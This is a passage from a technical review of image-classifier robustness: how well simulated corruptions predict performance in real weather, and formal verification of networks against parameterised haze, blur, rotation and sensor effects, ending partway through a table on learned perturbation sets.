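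### From corruptions to new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared simulated changes with differences between real collections of photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their unmodified photographs included ImageNetV2, which another team gathered by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. They also used frames from two video collections.

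A model can do well on new photographs simply because it is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new photographs, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. They define effective robustness as

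$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new photographs, and $\beta$ predicts the second from the first, using the results of ordinary models. A positive $\rho$ means that a model does better on the new photographs than its standard accuracy would suggest. That alone does not make a training method useful, since the method might lower both accuracies. They therefore also report relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that the method brings about.

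Effective robustness to simulated corruptions hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, with correlations of 0.24 and −0.01. For attacks within a norm ball, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.26. Robustness to corruptions was a better predictor of performance on two collections of single video frames, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52.

Neighbouring video frames are the closest natural counterpart to a norm ball, because a person sees them as almost identical. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst frame among up to 20 neighbours. On one of the video collections, networks trained for norm-ball robustness were on average 6.7 percentage points more accurate than their standard accuracy predicted, a margin called effective robustness, but their standard accuracy was low. Among versions of ResNet-50, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points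 less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary network. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, however, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

The networks that Kireev and colleagues tuned for corruptions did not do better on real images either. With the best $\ell_2$ radius, accuracy stayed at 33.2% on artistic renditions and fell from 5.9% to 5.5% on photographs that other researchers had selected as hard.

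None of these collections isolates the effect of weather. Their photographs also differ from ImageNet's in viewpoint, background and how people chose them, so a low correlation on ImageNetV2 doesn't settle whether simulated fog predicts real fog. Taori and colleagues accept that particular corruptions may be informative even if the average is not. Simulated brightness and blur, for example, tracked performance on new photographs better than most other corruptions did. But models trained on brightness or blur gained little effective robustness on those photographs. Training on a simulated corruption may therefore raise a model's test score while making that score a worse predictor of performance on real photographs.

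### Choosing corruptions that predict better

Some of the weakness may lie in the mixture of corruptions. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) began with 40 types of corruption and measured how far each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on either one makes a network more robust to the other. The paper then used the overlaps to sort the corruptions into six categories. Five have a clear visual theme (spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

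Across 21 models, the accuracy losses caused by two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different categories, so a model's result on blur is a very weak predictor of its result on colour.

Laugros and colleagues used several methods to choose image corruptions, generated 1,000 random sets with each, and compared the sets with five collections of natural images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and hand-drawn sketches. Sets of six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural collections. The average rose to 0.716 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and to 0.748 with three from each. Making the categories unequal in size lowered the correlation. The existing benchmark ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which consists of sequences of slightly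 altered images, averaged no more than 0.702. However, both predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the new sets did, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

These correlations are much higher than most of those that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things, because Laugros and colleagues used the raw loss of accuracy without subtracting what a model's standard accuracy would predict. With only 21 models, a different selection could also shift a correlation by more than the gap between 0.702 and 0.748. Laugros and colleagues' advice to cover many categories evenly is sensible for a developer who does not know what changes a model will encounter. The safety team with the haze requirement does know, and a balanced average would give too little weight to the haze result it needs.

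### Simulated and recorded weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) makes a more direct comparison, using street scenes. It tests networks on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. The networks cover more than two dozen combinations of designs, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). All were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany.

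Each network labelled two sets of images. One consisted of Cityscapes validation images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions applied at severity 3, since earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The other was ACDC, which contains photographs taken in similar places in real fog, rain and snow and at night. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes.

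The researchers correlated the two scores across the networks. The last column of the table converts their correlations into the chance that, of two networks picked at random, the one that does better in simulation also does better on the recorded images. A value of 50% is no better than guessing. The conversion assumes that the scores follow a joint normal distribution.

| Simulated corruption | Recorded condition | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
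|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to collect images. Their data support this reasonably well for comparing networks across mixed bad weather. Two other measures of accuracy gave correlations between 0.688 and 0.858, and a network's worst score on any corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. But the correlations use raw scores, so part of the agreement may only reflect that some networks are better in all conditions, including clear weather.

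The conclusion is much too strong for fog. The correlation is 0.349, so a linear fit to the simulated scores explains only about 12% of the variation in the real ones. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge this and say that synthetic fog does not accurately represent real atmospheric distortion. The haze requirement depends on the fog row of the table, and a good average over snow, noise and compression does not make that correlation any stronger.

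The weak result for night is less surprising, because changing the brightness of a whole image does little to reproduce a street where headlights shine into the camera and everything between the lamps is nearly black. The result counts against using brightness as a substitute for night, but a better simulation of night might predict performance well.

More surprisingly, simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The frost program lays a semi-transparent photograph of ice over the image, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that networks may respond to this overlay much as they respond to fog. Frost might also simply separate strong networks from weak ones well. In either case, a developer cannot assume that a corruption named after a condition is the best test for it.

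The simulated fog is unrealistic partly because it ignores distance, whereas real fog obscures distant objects most. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. Its fog thickens with distance, according to a standard optical formula. If a photograph has no measured distances, another network can estimate them, so the method also works on collections such as ImageNet.

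This fog is more physically plausible, but that does not show that it predicts performance in real fog. Kar and colleagues report that the weaknesses their corruptions expose correlate well with those exposed by photorealistic synthesis, but that is also a simulation. They set the severity of their fog so that its images were, on average, as similar to the clear images as those with the older fog, again without reference to visibility. Agnihotri and colleagues list these corruptions as future work, and a comparison with ACDC's foggy photographs would be a natural test.

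### Ranking models and setting a limit

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real performance would not show whether the safety team's classifier tolerates haze at 100 metres of visibility. Suppose four networks score 70, 65, 60 and 55 in simulated fog, and 40, 35, 30 and 25 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, because subtracting the same amount from every score does not affect it. A developer could use the simulation to choose the best network, but taking its simulated score of 70 as a forecast for real fog would overestimate its performance by 30 points.

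The correlation of 0.867 for snow has the same limitation. It supports using simulated snow to shortlist networks, but it can't be used to determine how dense snow must be before any of them fails, because Agnihotri and colleagues tested a single severity and each network has one overall score per recorded condition.

An average over pixels can also hide the failure that matters. If an image contains ten nearby cars of 10,000 pixels each and one distant car of 100 pixels, a network that misses only the distant car still labels 99.9% of the car pixels correctly.

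To measure tolerance directly, the team would need to photograph cars at the stated distance in haze of known visibility and count how many the classifier misses. If it missed none in 300 independent trials, the team could be 95% confident that the true miss rate under those conditions was below about 1%. Repeating this for every road, car and density of haze would be very expensive. The team could simulate the remaining conditions if it first checked the simulator's results against recordings of the same scenes at several visibilities. The simulator would need a setting that corresponds to visibility in metres, which the five severity levels of ImageNet-C do not provide.

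## Can a physical change be written as a formula and verified?

An engineer can write some physical changes as formulas and verify a network against them, provided that a few numbers control the change. Such a formula is a parameterised transformation. It takes the original image $x_0$ and a setting $a$, such as the density of haze or an angle of rotation, and produces the changed image $T(x_0,a)$. The engineer attaches the formula to the front of the network and asks a verifier to prove

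$$\text{for every } a \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } A:\quad \mathrm{class}(f(T(x_0,a)))=\mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

The photograph $x_0$ stays fixed, so the combined program has only one input, the haze density $a$. For the vehicle's camera, the verifier therefore searches a range of densities instead of a region with 65,536 dimensions. The proof covers only the images that the formula produces, so its value depends on how closely they resemble pictures the camera takes in real haze.

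### Two pixels in haze

Take an image with two pixels, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.2$, and a classifier that computes the score $p_1-p_2-0.35$ and reports "car" when the score is positive. On a clear day the score is 0.35. Haze of density $a$ mixes each pixel with a light grey of 0.8, so that $p$ becomes $(1-a)p+0.8a$. The grey cancels when the classifier subtracts one pixel from the other, which leaves

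$$(1-a)(0.9-0.2)-0.35 = 0.35-0.7a$$

The score is positive for every density below 0.5. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many hazy images.

Verification with a norm ball covers a smaller range of haze densities. The most harmful change inside the ball darkens the first pixel by $\varepsilon$ and lightens the second by $\varepsilon$, which lowers the score to $0.35-2\varepsilon$. The largest safe ball therefore has a radius of 0.175. Haze lightens the second pixel by $0.6a$, so the hazy image leaves that ball once $a$ exceeds about 0.29. For densities between 0.29 and 0.5, the classifier is right, but this can't be proved with a norm ball. The ball includes images in which the first pixel is darkened by the full 0.175, whereas haze of density 0.29 darkens it by only 0.03.

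The benefit comes from keeping the pixels linked, and a careless encoding can lose it. Suppose the pixels are 0.7 and 0.2 and the score is $p_1-p_2-0.25$. Haze now lightens both pixels, and the true limit is again a density of 0.5. If the engineer gives the verifier only a separate interval for each pixel, the intervals also allow an image in which haze lightens the second pixel but not the first. The verifier can then prove the property only up to a density of about 0.42. The separate intervals form an over-approximation, a region that contains every image the formula produces and others that it doesn't.

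A real network's score does not change linearly with density, so the verifier may have to split the problem into smaller ones to reach an answer. When density is the only parameter, the verifier can halve its range as often as necessary with little computation. Halving the range of every pixel just once would create $2^{65536}$ subproblems.

### Haze on traffic signs

Colin Paterson, one of the three researchers who asked for "contextually relevant" verification in 2019, later helped build a tool for it. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies the haze formula from the two-pixel example to colour photographs, replacing the grey with a haze colour. The researchers encoded the formula in Marabou, a verifier for networks made of linear steps and simple switches such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoding is exact because each pixel of the hazy image is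 a linear function of the haze density. Marabou is complete, which means that it always reaches a definite answer given enough time.

Because time was limited, Paterson and colleagues verified only 30 images of one class of speed-limit sign on each of two small networks, then did the same with 30 CIFAR-10 thumbnails. The traffic-sign networks were 82% and 85% accurate on clear images, and the CIFAR-10 networks were less than 50% accurate.

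Even so, the results show that a network's robustness within a norm ball is a poor guide to its robustness to haze. On one sign, the second network tolerated three times as large a pixelwise change as the first (0.006 against 0.002) but less haze (a density of 0.525 against 0.623). On another sign, both networks had a pixelwise limit of 0.002, yet one tolerated twice as much haze as the other (0.451 against 0.225).

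DeepCert can also search for the limit by testing. It first tries a haze density of 0.5, then repeatedly halves the interval in which the network's answer changes from right to wrong. For the 30 traffic signs, the tests and the proofs gave the same limits. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, testing put the limit at 0.365, but Marabou found an error at 0.0723, where the network labelled the truck an automobile. The error was still there at 0.15, but by 0.18 the label was correct again. The search relies on the assumption that if some haze causes an error, denser haze will too, so it never tried thin haze. Similarly, a vehicle that fails to detect a car in light mist but detects it in thicker mist could easily pass a test drive in fog.

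One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze. At a density of 1, the image contains only the haze colour, and the two most accurate networks both assigned that blank image to this class. Similarly, a classifier that reported "car" for every blank image would pass any haze proof that used only photographs of cars. The safety team therefore also needs hazy pictures of empty roads, on which the classifier must not report a car.

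DeepCert also includes formulas for contrast and blur, but Paterson and colleagues tested these without verifying them. Their contrast formula turns a pixel $x$ into $(x-0.5\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\varepsilon$ is now the strength of the change. The division makes the formula non-linear in $\varepsilon$, but if the engineer uses $s=1/(1-\varepsilon)$ as the setting instead, it becomes $0.5+s(x-0.5)$, which is linear in $s$, and ReLU units can perform the cut-offs. Whether a verifier accepts a formula can therefore depend on how the engineer writes it.

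### Camera shake

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The grid of weights is a kernel, and applying it across an image is a convolution. For a perfectly sharp picture the kernel has a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. If the camera shakes diagonally across three pixels during the exposure, the centre and two diagonal neighbours get a third each. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, join the two kernels by a straight line with one setting, $z$:

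$$K(z)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&\tfrac{z}{3}\\[2pt]0&1-\tfrac{2z}{3}&0\\[2pt]\tfrac{z}{3}&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

At $z=0$ the picture is unchanged, and at $z=1$ it is fully blurred. The weights always add up to 1, so the picture keeps its brightness. Since the photograph is fixed, every blurred pixel is linear in $z$, so one extra layer in front of the network reproduces the blur exactly. The verifier loses precision only when it approximates the network's own non-linear steps.

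An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022) was designed to cover every kernel of a given size at once. It let each pixel vary independently between the darkest and lightest values in its neighbourhood. Along a black–white edge, this permits any pattern of black and white pixels. When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method, it verified no images on any of their four sets of networks, even with 3 × 3 kernels.

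Their own method worked on ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training). They selected 50 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the number of these images for which they proved that the network's decision stays the same at every strength from $z=0$ to $z=1$.

| Change | 3 × 3 kernel | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
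| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| Equal blur in all directions | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Shake at 0° | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Shake at 45° | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Shake at 90° | 42 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| Shake at 135° | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

For each remaining image, the verifier found a specific strength at which the network fails, and no query reached the 30-minute time limit. The low numbers on the right therefore reflect the network's failures rather than the verifier's limits. A nine-pixel-wide blur is severe on a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a person might fail on some of those images too.

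The setting $z$ controls how much of a nine-pixel smear is mixed into the sharp picture, not how long the shake is. At $z=0.5$, the two are mixed evenly. A real shake of about half the length gives a five-pixel smear with no sharp picture underneath, which no value of $z$ in the nine-pixel formula can produce. An engineer would therefore have to run a separate proof for each length and direction. On a set of MNIST networks, Brückner and Lomuscio verified 36 of 45 images against the full nine-pixel shake at 90°, but only 13 of 45 at 135°. Because results can differ this much by direction, proofs for four directions are weak evidence about a fifth.

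### Rotation

Rotation is harder to encode because it moves pixels. A program fills each pixel of the rotated picture by finding which point of the original lands there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest four (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, the point moves across the original, and the pixel's value changes nonlinearly with the angle.

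The first verifiers for rotation bounded each step of this calculation separately and lost precision at every one. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treat the whole calculation as one function from the angle to the pixel's value, and enclose its curve between two straight lines. They illustrate their method, DeepG, with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns through angles $\varphi$ from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians):

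1. DeepG computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. An optimiser then finds the line that stays below all five points while lying as close to them as possible on average, which is $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
2. This line may be wrong away from the samples. At an angle of 0 its height is 1.07, although no pixel can exceed 1. DeepG therefore calculates a limit on how fast the value can change with the angle, so that the value in the middle of a short interval restricts it over the whole interval. By cutting the intervals smaller and smaller, DeepG establishes that the line is nowhere more than 0.10 too high.
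3. DeepG lowers the line by that amount. The result, $0.97-0.90\varphi$, is a valid lower bound for every angle in the range.

The method builds an upper line in the same way and does this for every pixel. It also handles sequences of transformations, such as a rotation followed by a change of brightness and contrast, because it needs only the final value of each pixel. The remaining looseness comes from the gap between the lines, within which each pixel may vary independently of the others. This gap shrinks when the range of angles is smaller.

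In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DeepG for graphics processors. They work at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces the optimiser with a direct formula and the repeated cutting with a fixed grid, so it can process all the pixels at once. They ran DeepG and Super-DeepG on the first 100 test images of each collection.

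| Images and angles | Correct without rotation | Proven by each version | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30° either way | 98 | 98 | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10° either way | 74 | 65 | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The extra speed lets the engineer divide the range into smaller pieces. When Cohen and colleagues used pieces of 6° instead of 1° on MNIST, they could verify only 86 images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes bounds made of several connected line segments, which follow the curve more closely. With 6° pieces, this method verified 91 images but took 28 seconds per image. Super-DeepG with 1° pieces verified more images, in less than half a second each.

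Results are worse on more varied images. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Super-DeepG proved a network robust to rotations of up to 5° on 18 of 100 images. That network had not been trained for this purpose. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) instead trains networks so that very fast, loose bounds are enough to prove them robust. Cohen and colleagues also tried Super-DeepG on one of these networks. It classified only 26% of unrotated TinyImageNet images correctly, and they could prove it robust to rotations of up to 5° on 13%. All of these results concern classifiers. A runway system requires object detection, which Cohen and colleagues name as their next step.

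### Random settings

Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks because it uses only their outputs. The engineer runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to that most common answer, not to the network's answer for a single picture.

Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose each copy gets a random change of brightness from a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.05$, and all of 1,000 copies receive the label "car". The engineer can then be 99.9% confident that the network fails on less than 0.69% of the curve. In the worst case all the failures lie together in one tail, beyond 2.46 standard deviations. If the original photograph gets brighter, the whole curve slides towards that tail, but half of it enters the tail only after a slide of $2.46\times0.05=0.123$. "Car" keeps its majority until then. In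 general, if the probability of "car" is at least $p$, the vote tolerates any change up to

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies.

The argument works because two changes of brightness add up to one larger change if the program does not cut off values at 0 or 1. Layers of uniform haze also add up when a layer of density $a$ is measured as $-\ln(1-a)$, because two layers with densities $a$ and $b$ let through a fraction $(1-a)(1-b)$ of the original contrast. This quantity cannot be negative, so the engineer would need a different random distribution and a different formula for the radius.

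Rotating a picture twice is not quite the same as rotating it once by the total angle, because the program interpolates twice. Scaling has the same problem. *TSS* (2020) handles this by choosing closely spaced angles or scaling factors and bounding the Euclidean distance from any image in between to the nearest image at a chosen value. Random pixel noise then has to make the vote robust over that distance. Shrinking a picture adds a complication because it leaves a black border, and a pixel's value jumps when the border reaches it.

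A moving camera raises a harder problem because its effect on the picture can depend on the scene. If a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels tilts by 2°, everything near the centre of the picture moves by about 9 pixels. If it slides sideways by 10 centimetres, a car 5 metres away moves by 5 pixels, a car 50 metres away moves by half a pixel, and surfaces that were hidden come into view. No formula can produce this new picture from the old one alone. An engineer with a three-dimensional model of the scene could render views from random camera positions and smooth over them. But the vote also needs altered copies of every picture taken in traffic, so the vehicle would need such a model of each new scene while driving.

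Researchers disagree about whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* describes probabilistic methods as inherently unsound because they can label a region robust when it contains a failure, and Cohen and colleagues exclude them for the same reason. At 99.9% confidence, a team that certified 10,000 photographs could expect up to ten false certificates. This risk is small compared with the chance that the formula itself is wrong. For a vehicle, the computation required for voting is a more serious objection. If its camera takes 30 pictures a second, a vote of 1,000 on each picture would require 30,000 runs of the network every second.

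### A formula from the sensor's manufacturer

Few of these formulas come with evidence that they hold for a particular piece of equipment. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) had such evidence for an airborne wildfire detector. The work was a project between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Elbit Systems, a defence company. The detector searches infrared images for new fires. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the optics spread its energy over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. The exact pattern differs slightly even between two sensors of the same model.

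The manufacturer supplied a function that computes the pattern from the fire's position within its pixel (two numbers) and the amount of sensor blur. Laboratory measurements had confirmed that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Refaeli and colleagues added the fire's intensity as a fourth setting. They then inserted the fire into a real background and asked whether the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every combination of the four settings within the operating range. This property is closer to what a user wants than local robustness, because it requires the detector's answer to be correct, not just unchanged.

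The manufacturer's function contains operations that verifiers do not support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network of 18,521 parameters to approximate it and placed that network in front of the detector, which has 92,481 parameters. The approximation's errors stayed below the noise level on the examples they checked, but nobody has proved that this holds between those examples. A proof about the combined network does not cover a blur that the small network gets wrong. The researchers plan to verify the small network too.

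They also checked a simpler property with one setting, namely that the score never drops below its starting value as a fire grows up to twice as intense.

| Property | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger fire never lowers the score | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The detector reports the fire under every permitted blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The verifier settled every query about intensity within five minutes. A counterexample there is not necessarily a missed fire, since the score may fall and still exceed the threshold, but it is striking that a stronger fire could lower the score on 44% of the backgrounds. A counterexample for blur does mean a missed fire. The verifier found these in 44 seconds on average, whereas a proof took more than two hours, and it left 62% of the blur queries unsettled after four hours each. (The paper's description of the set-up mentions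 1,698 blur queries, but its results add up to 2,011.)

The detector is less than a hundredth of the size of the ResNet18 that Brückner and Lomuscio verified, so size alone does not determine what a verifier can handle. Brückner and Lomuscio's blur had one setting and entered the network through a single linear layer, while the wildfire blur has four settings and passes through another network first. Refaeli and colleagues expect verifiers will have to improve before companies can use them routinely, partly because industrial networks are often larger than those in their study.

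### What the formula leaves out

Paterson and colleagues describe uniform haze as a simplifying assumption. In real haze, the fraction of light that survives the journey from an object to the camera shrinks exponentially with distance. A pixel $x_i$ that shows something $d_i$ metres away becomes

$$e^{-\beta d_i}\,x_i+\left(1-e^{-\beta d_i}\right)C$$

where $C$ is the haze colour and $\beta$ measures how thick the haze is per metre. Return to the two pixels, and suppose the second shows something twice as far away as the first. If a fraction $u$ of the light survives from the first, $u^2$ survives from the second, and the score becomes $0.1u+0.6u^2-0.35$. It reaches zero at $u\approx0.68$, when the density at the nearer pixel is only 0.32. At a density of 0.4 the proof for uniform haze is still valid, but in haze that thickens with distance the classifier has already lost the car.

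Another advantage of the formula with distance is that its setting, $\beta$, has a physical unit. Under a common convention, visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast survives, so $\beta$ is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, haze replaces 78% of the light from a car 50 metres away. To use the formula, the engineer needs the distance of every pixel, for example from a laser scanner. Each pixel's value then follows a curve that depends only on $\beta$, and straight lines could enclose this curve as they do for rotation.

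Changes also occur together. Haze brightens the picture, and the camera's exposure software may respond by darkening it. If the software multiplies every pixel by $g$, the two-pixel score in uniform haze of density $a$ is $0.7(1-a)g-0.35$. The classifier detects the car at any $g$ above 0.5 when there is no haze, and at any density below 0.5 when there is no darkening. But a density of 0.4 together with $g=0.8$ gives −0.014, and the classifier misses the car. Separate proofs for haze and darkening would have missed this failure. A joint proof is harder because it must handle the product of the two settings, which is not linear, and many more pieces. Cutting one range into 20 pieces gives 20 problems, but cutting each of four ranges into 20 gives 160,000.

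Some effects are missing from all these formulas. When a program rotates a picture, it has no data to fill the new corners, where a real camera would see more road. Paterson and colleagues mention raindrops that distort only part of the lens. In *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025) point to changes in the frequency domain, which alter the fine and coarse patterns that make up an image. They observe that existing frameworks verify robustness to changes in pixels or in a generative model's latent code, while other research has found networks vulnerable to changes in frequency.

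An engineer can allow for some of these errors by placing a small norm ball around every image that the formula produces. If real pixels differ from the formula's by at most $\eta$, the two-pixel score is at least $0.35-0.7a-2\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$, the proof then covers densities up to 0.35. The environmental assumption $E$, which said that every hazy picture $C(s,h)$ lies close to some clear photograph, becomes

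$$\|C(s,h)-T(x_0,a)\|\le\eta\quad\text{for some } x_0 \text{ in } D \text{ and some } a\le A$$

This new assumption is more plausible because the ball has to cover only the formula's error, not the haze itself. The engineer can estimate $\eta$ by photographing the same scene in clear and hazy weather. That measurement is essential because simulated fog has been a poor predictor of performance in real fog. The ball brings back all 65,536 dimensions, however, which makes the proof harder. The assumption also still requires a photograph $x_0$ of nearly the same scene, which the manufacturer will not have for every road.

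### The program that runs on the vehicle

The vehicle's program rounds after every operation, unlike the ideal network that a verifier usually analyses, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example. In a common 64-bit number format with downward rounding, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent $2^{53}+1$ and rounds it down to $2^{53}$. Calculating $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ instead gives 1. Graphics processors split a sum among many parallel units, and the order of the additions can differ between chips or even between runs.

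Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, for instance by swapping the two classes on one type of hardware. The ideal version of the network behaves well, so a verifier approves it. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to the attack, including ones that handle their own rounding errors correctly. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help either, because the vehicle's computer will still round.

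The attack requires someone who can tamper with the network and knows a good deal about the hardware. In an honestly trained network, rounding normally changes a score very little, and it can reverse a decision only when the score is close to the boundary. The two-pixel classifier is at risk just below a density of 0.5, where its score is almost zero. A developer can require a proof that the score stays above some margin, and compare that margin with the differences measured on the actual chip. This is sensible, but measuring samples does not prove that larger differences cannot occur on other inputs. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as one way to make proofs hold for the deployed program.

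For a simple formula, the engineer can instead run every image it can produce through the real system. Suppose the camera outputs whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the haze has the value 204, which is 0.8 on the old scale. As uniform haze thickens, each pixel moves towards 204 one step at a time, and pixels with the same starting value move together. Over all 256 starting values this makes 22,236 steps, so a photograph has at most 22,237 different hazy versions. A computer can check them all in minutes, using the same chip and software as the vehicle. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) uses the same principle for filters such as averaging, whose kernel size is a whole number no larger than the image, so there are fewer versions than the image has rows. The number of versions grows quickly when changes combine, and if the chip's results vary from run to run, testing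 each version once is not conclusive. But for a change with a single setting, an exhaustive test would have caught the case where the truck disappeared in thin haze.

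## Can the set of relevant changes be learned from data when no formula exists?

No one has written a short formula for how raindrops on a lens, snow stuck to a road sign or shifting daylight alter a picture. An engineer with photographs of such a change can train a generative model on them and verify the classifier on the pictures the model produces. Researchers have completed such proofs for small networks, but they have much less evidence that the generated pictures include the ones a real camera would take.

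### A generator in place of a formula

A generative model, or generator, takes the original image $x_0$ and a latent code $z$, which is a short list of numbers, and produces a changed image $g(x_0,z)$. One code might give light snow and another heavy snow. The engineer joins the generator to the front of the classifier and asks a verifier to prove

$$\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le r:\quad \mathrm{class}(f(g(x_0,z)))=y$$

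where $y$ is the correct label. The statement has the same form as a proof about haze density, with the code in place of the density. But haze density has a definition in optics, whereas the numbers in a latent code acquire whatever meaning they have during training. The radius $r$ has no unit, so a proof at $r=0.5$ does not translate into centimetres of snow or metres of visibility.

### What a learned set should contain

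Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a changed version of it. The learned perturbation set of an image contains everything that the generator produces from codes within a fixed radius. They ask two things of such a set:

- *Necessary subset:* for every real changed image, the set contains a close approximation of it.
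- *Sufficient likelihood:* codes drawn at random produce images like the real changed one with reasonable probability.

Verification depends on the first condition, because a set that misses real snow cannot support a claim about snow. This condition is too easy to meet on its own, since the set of all possible images meets it. The second condition discourages such oversized sets, because a generator that spreads its codes over every possible image will rarely produce the right one. But it does not exclude every bad image, and a verifier checks all codes, however improbable. If one code in a million erases the car from the picture, the classifier must still label that picture "car" to pass.

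Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks that train together:

1. The encoder receives both images of a pair and outputs a bell curve of codes, described by a mean and a spread for each number in the code.
2. The decoder receives the original image and a code drawn from that curve, and tries to reproduce the changed image.
3. The prior network receives only the original image and tries to predict the encoder's bell curve.

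Training reduces the decoder's error and the gap between the two curves. Closing the gap matters because the engineer will later have an original image without its changed partner, and must rely on the prior network to say which codes are plausible. If $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and spread that it predicts, the learned set is

$$S(x)=\{\,g(x,\ \mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u) : \|u\|\le r\,\}$$

The centre of the region, $u=0$, gives a typical change, which need not be the unaltered photograph.

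Wong and Kolter prove that a low training loss implies both conditions. For the first condition, suppose the decoder's squared error averages 0.01 over the encoder's bell curve of codes, and 99% of that curve lies within a certain radius. At least one code within that radius must then have an error of 0.01/0.99 or less. If they all had larger errors, those codes alone would push the average above 0.01. The rest of the proof transfers this result to the prior network's bell curve, and the radius has to grow with the gap between the two curves.

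In practice the gap is large, with an average KL divergence of 69.3 for corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The theorem adds at least the square root of twice that number to the radius, so it guarantees a close match only within a radius of more than 11.8. The experiments only test radii up to 10.2, so direct measurements on test images are better evidence than the theorem.

For those experiments, Wong and Kolter trained the generator on 12 of the simulated corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, at the highest severity. They then searched within a given radius for the code that did the most damage to each classifier. Half the corrupted images have encodings within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters have encodings within 10.2.

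| Training of the CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean images | Corrupted images | Worst code within 3.9 | Worst code within 10.2 |
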